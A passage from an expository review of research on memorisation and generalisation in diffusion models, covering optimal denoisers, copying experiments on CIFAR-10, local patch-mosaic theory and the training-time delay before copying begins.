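from a large $\sigma$ down to zero. Suppose the training set consists of the two numbers $-1$ and $1$. The weight of the point 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-2y/\sigma^2})$, and subtracting the weight of $-1$ gives

$$D^*(y,\sigma) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2).$$

The table follows one run that starts at $y = 3$ with $\sigma = 10$.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Current value $y$ | Denoiser's output |
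|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 1.00 |

At high noise, $y$ is almost equally likely to have come from either training point, so the denoiser outputs roughly their average. As the noise falls, its output approaches 1 if $y$ started positive and $-1$ if $y$ started negative, and $y$ ends at that point. Even if the two training points were a sample from all numbers between $-1$ and 1, this sampler would never produce 0.3.

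Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the same feedback for images. The closer the current image is to a training image, the larger the training image's weight and the stronger the pull towards it. In general, the equation exactly reverses the addition of noise, so it recovers the distribution that the noise was added to, which gives each training image probability $1/n$. A theorist who modelled the network as an unrestricted function and assumed successful training would predict that diffusion models only produce copies of their training images.

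### When diffusion models copy

Gu, Du and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023). They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With all 50,000 training images, none of 10,000 generated images was a copy at any point in training. With 1,000 training images and ten times the usual number of epochs, more than 90% were copies.

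They then estimated the largest training set from which at least 90% of generated images are copies.

| Model and images | Largest set with 90% copies |
|---|---|
| Standard model, 32 × 32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| Standard model, 16 × 16 pixels | just over 4,000 |
| Standard model, 8 × 8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| 2.5 times as wide, 32 × 32 pixels | about 5,000 |
| Six times as many blocks, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,000–2,000 |

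The wide model has 219 million parameters, about 14 for every pixel value in 5,000 colour images of this size. So lack of storage is probably not the only thing that keeps it from copying larger sets.

Random labels can make a diffusion model copy its training images. Diffusion models can take a label as an extra input, normally to control what they generate. When Gu and colleagues gave the training images random labels, more than 65% of the generated images were copies, even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in the training set. A likely reason is that the labels divide the training set into small groups, so the network has to fit only a few images for each label.

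Large commercial models can also copy their training images. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted a few from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Two networks with no training images in common

The absence of copies doesn't show that a network has learned anything general. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found stronger evidence by training pairs of networks on photographs of faces, with no photograph shared between the two networks in a pair. They then generated an image from each network, starting from the same noise. The networks were U-Nets with 7.6 million parameters. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again.

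With up to 100 training images each, both networks copied their training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set. Two optimal denoisers could not have done this, because each would have returned an image from its own set. This test is stricter than Attri and Guth's comparison of classifiers, which were all trained on the same images. In both cases, agreement alone doesn't prove that the networks are right.

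To find out what the networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the output changes with the input. Their networks have no additive constants, so near a given noisy image $y$ they compute

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (y \cdot e_k)\, e_k,$$

where the $e_k$ are patterns that depend on $y$. The network keeps a pattern if $\lambda_k$ is close to 1 and removes it as noise if $\lambda_k$ is close to 0. For photographs, the patterns it kept were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled the smooth areas between them.

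They suspected that this preference came from the network as well as from the faces, so they trained on images where it would be a disadvantage. One set showed a single disk that varied in only five ways: its position (two coordinates), its size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes all others. The network found those five but also kept some waves, which raised its error above the minimum. Networks trained on faces with rearranged pixels also did much worse than those trained on normal faces. The preference therefore helps with photographs but not with every kind of image.

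The bias towards wave patterns also depends on the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for this bias in convolutional diffusion models, but transformers did not appear to share it. The bias therefore can't be the general reason why diffusion models produce new images.

### The best local denoiser

Kamb and Ganguli also solved for the best function, but only among functions that share two properties of a convolutional network. The output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel, and the same rule applies at every position. The best denoiser under these two conditions again computes a weighted average, but separately for each pixel. It averages the centre pixels of all patches in all training images, weighting each patch by how well it matches the noisy patch around the pixel being denoised. Distant parts of the image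 can therefore move towards different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted optimum can generate only these two. With neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, the local denoiser generates images in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Many images meet this condition, including any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. For an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, there are about 4.9 million such striped patterns.

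This theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The formula involves no training, but they set the neighbourhood size at each noise level to match the trained networks. For the best architecture on each of four image collections, the median $r^2$ (the share of variation that the prediction explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the neighbourhoods are only about five pixels wide, so each part of the image develops without information about how many legs there already are.

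The fit is worse for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the local formula reached a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted optimum on the same images. These networks often turned the mosaic into a coherent object, which the theory does not explain.

### Copying takes longer with more data

Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network can produce new images at one point in training and copies later. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey-scale faces and tracked the images they generated during training. In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about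 $300n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training images. That is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. By these figures, a training set of more than about 330 images leaves time to stop after image quality levels off and before copies appear.

Wider networks reached both points sooner, by about the same proportion, so the number of images needed to avoid copying hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters. The delay was still proportional to $n$ when every step used the full training set, so that after a given number of steps each image had appeared equally often whatever the value of $n$. How often each image appears therefore doesn't fully explain the delay.

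Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the optimal denoiser. In the example with two training points, this denoiser is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, which has a slope of 100 at zero when $\sigma = 0.1$. If the data really came from all numbers between $-1$ and 1, the best denoiser at this noise level would be close to $y$ over most of the range, with a slope of about 1. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, as they do in classification, so they get close to the smooth denoiser long before they fit the sharp steps between training points. Until they fit those steps, they generate new values.

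They also analysed a simpler model, with Gaussian data and a network that trains only its output layer. As in the kernel theory of classifiers, the eigenvalues of a fixed matrix determine how fast the network learns. When there are many more neurons than examples, the relevant eigenvalues form two separate groups. The large ones govern learning about the distribution, which takes a time that doesn't depend on $n$, while the small ones govern fitting individual examples, which takes a time proportional to $n$. If there are more examples than neurons, the network can't memorise them however long it trains.

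*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found that the time to memorise is proportional to the size of the training set. It also reports a case where stopping early isn't enough. A diffusion model trained on a moderate number of sequences from a simple artificial grammar had learned only the lowest-level rules when it started to memorise.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) considers networks too small to memorise all their training data. It proposes comparing the training losses of two reference models, one that memorises and one that generalises. In the paper's experiments, the point where the two losses crossed predicted when trained networks switched between copying training samples and generating new ones.

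### Is the puzzle solved?

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider the absence of copies largely explained, because people stop training on large data sets long before copying would begin. They trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and confirmed that the delay before copying is proportional to the number of images. Larger networks began to copy sooner but also produced better images before that point, so a simple ratio of parameters to examples doesn't predict both effects. Smaller batches and larger step sizes also improved the best images produced before copying began.

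The delay explains why copies are rare but not why the images are good, since a model that outputs pure noise doesn't copy either. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, which means the images are not copies, from fidelity, which means they match the true distribution. The usual measures of image quality compare the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. They gave almost the same result whether the real images came from the training set or the test set, even while the network went from generating new images to generating copies. In some CIFAR-10 runs, quality got worse for a while and then improved again as the training loss fell. Marion and Wu have no explanation for this and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

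*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), however, treats it as an open question whether diffusion models truly generalise. It cites a 2025 result by Bertrand and colleagues that generalisation occurs precisely when the network fails to fit the optimal function.

A network can also move part of the way towards that function without producing copies. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), which develops a theory for wide networks in the lazy regime, notes that models can overfit the training objective and still generate new images instead of reproducing training images. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports this in state-of-the-art models. The models removed noise better from training images than from unseen ones, and this gap grew as training went on. While they generated new images, their intermediate predictions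 also moved closer to the training images than to comparable unseen images.
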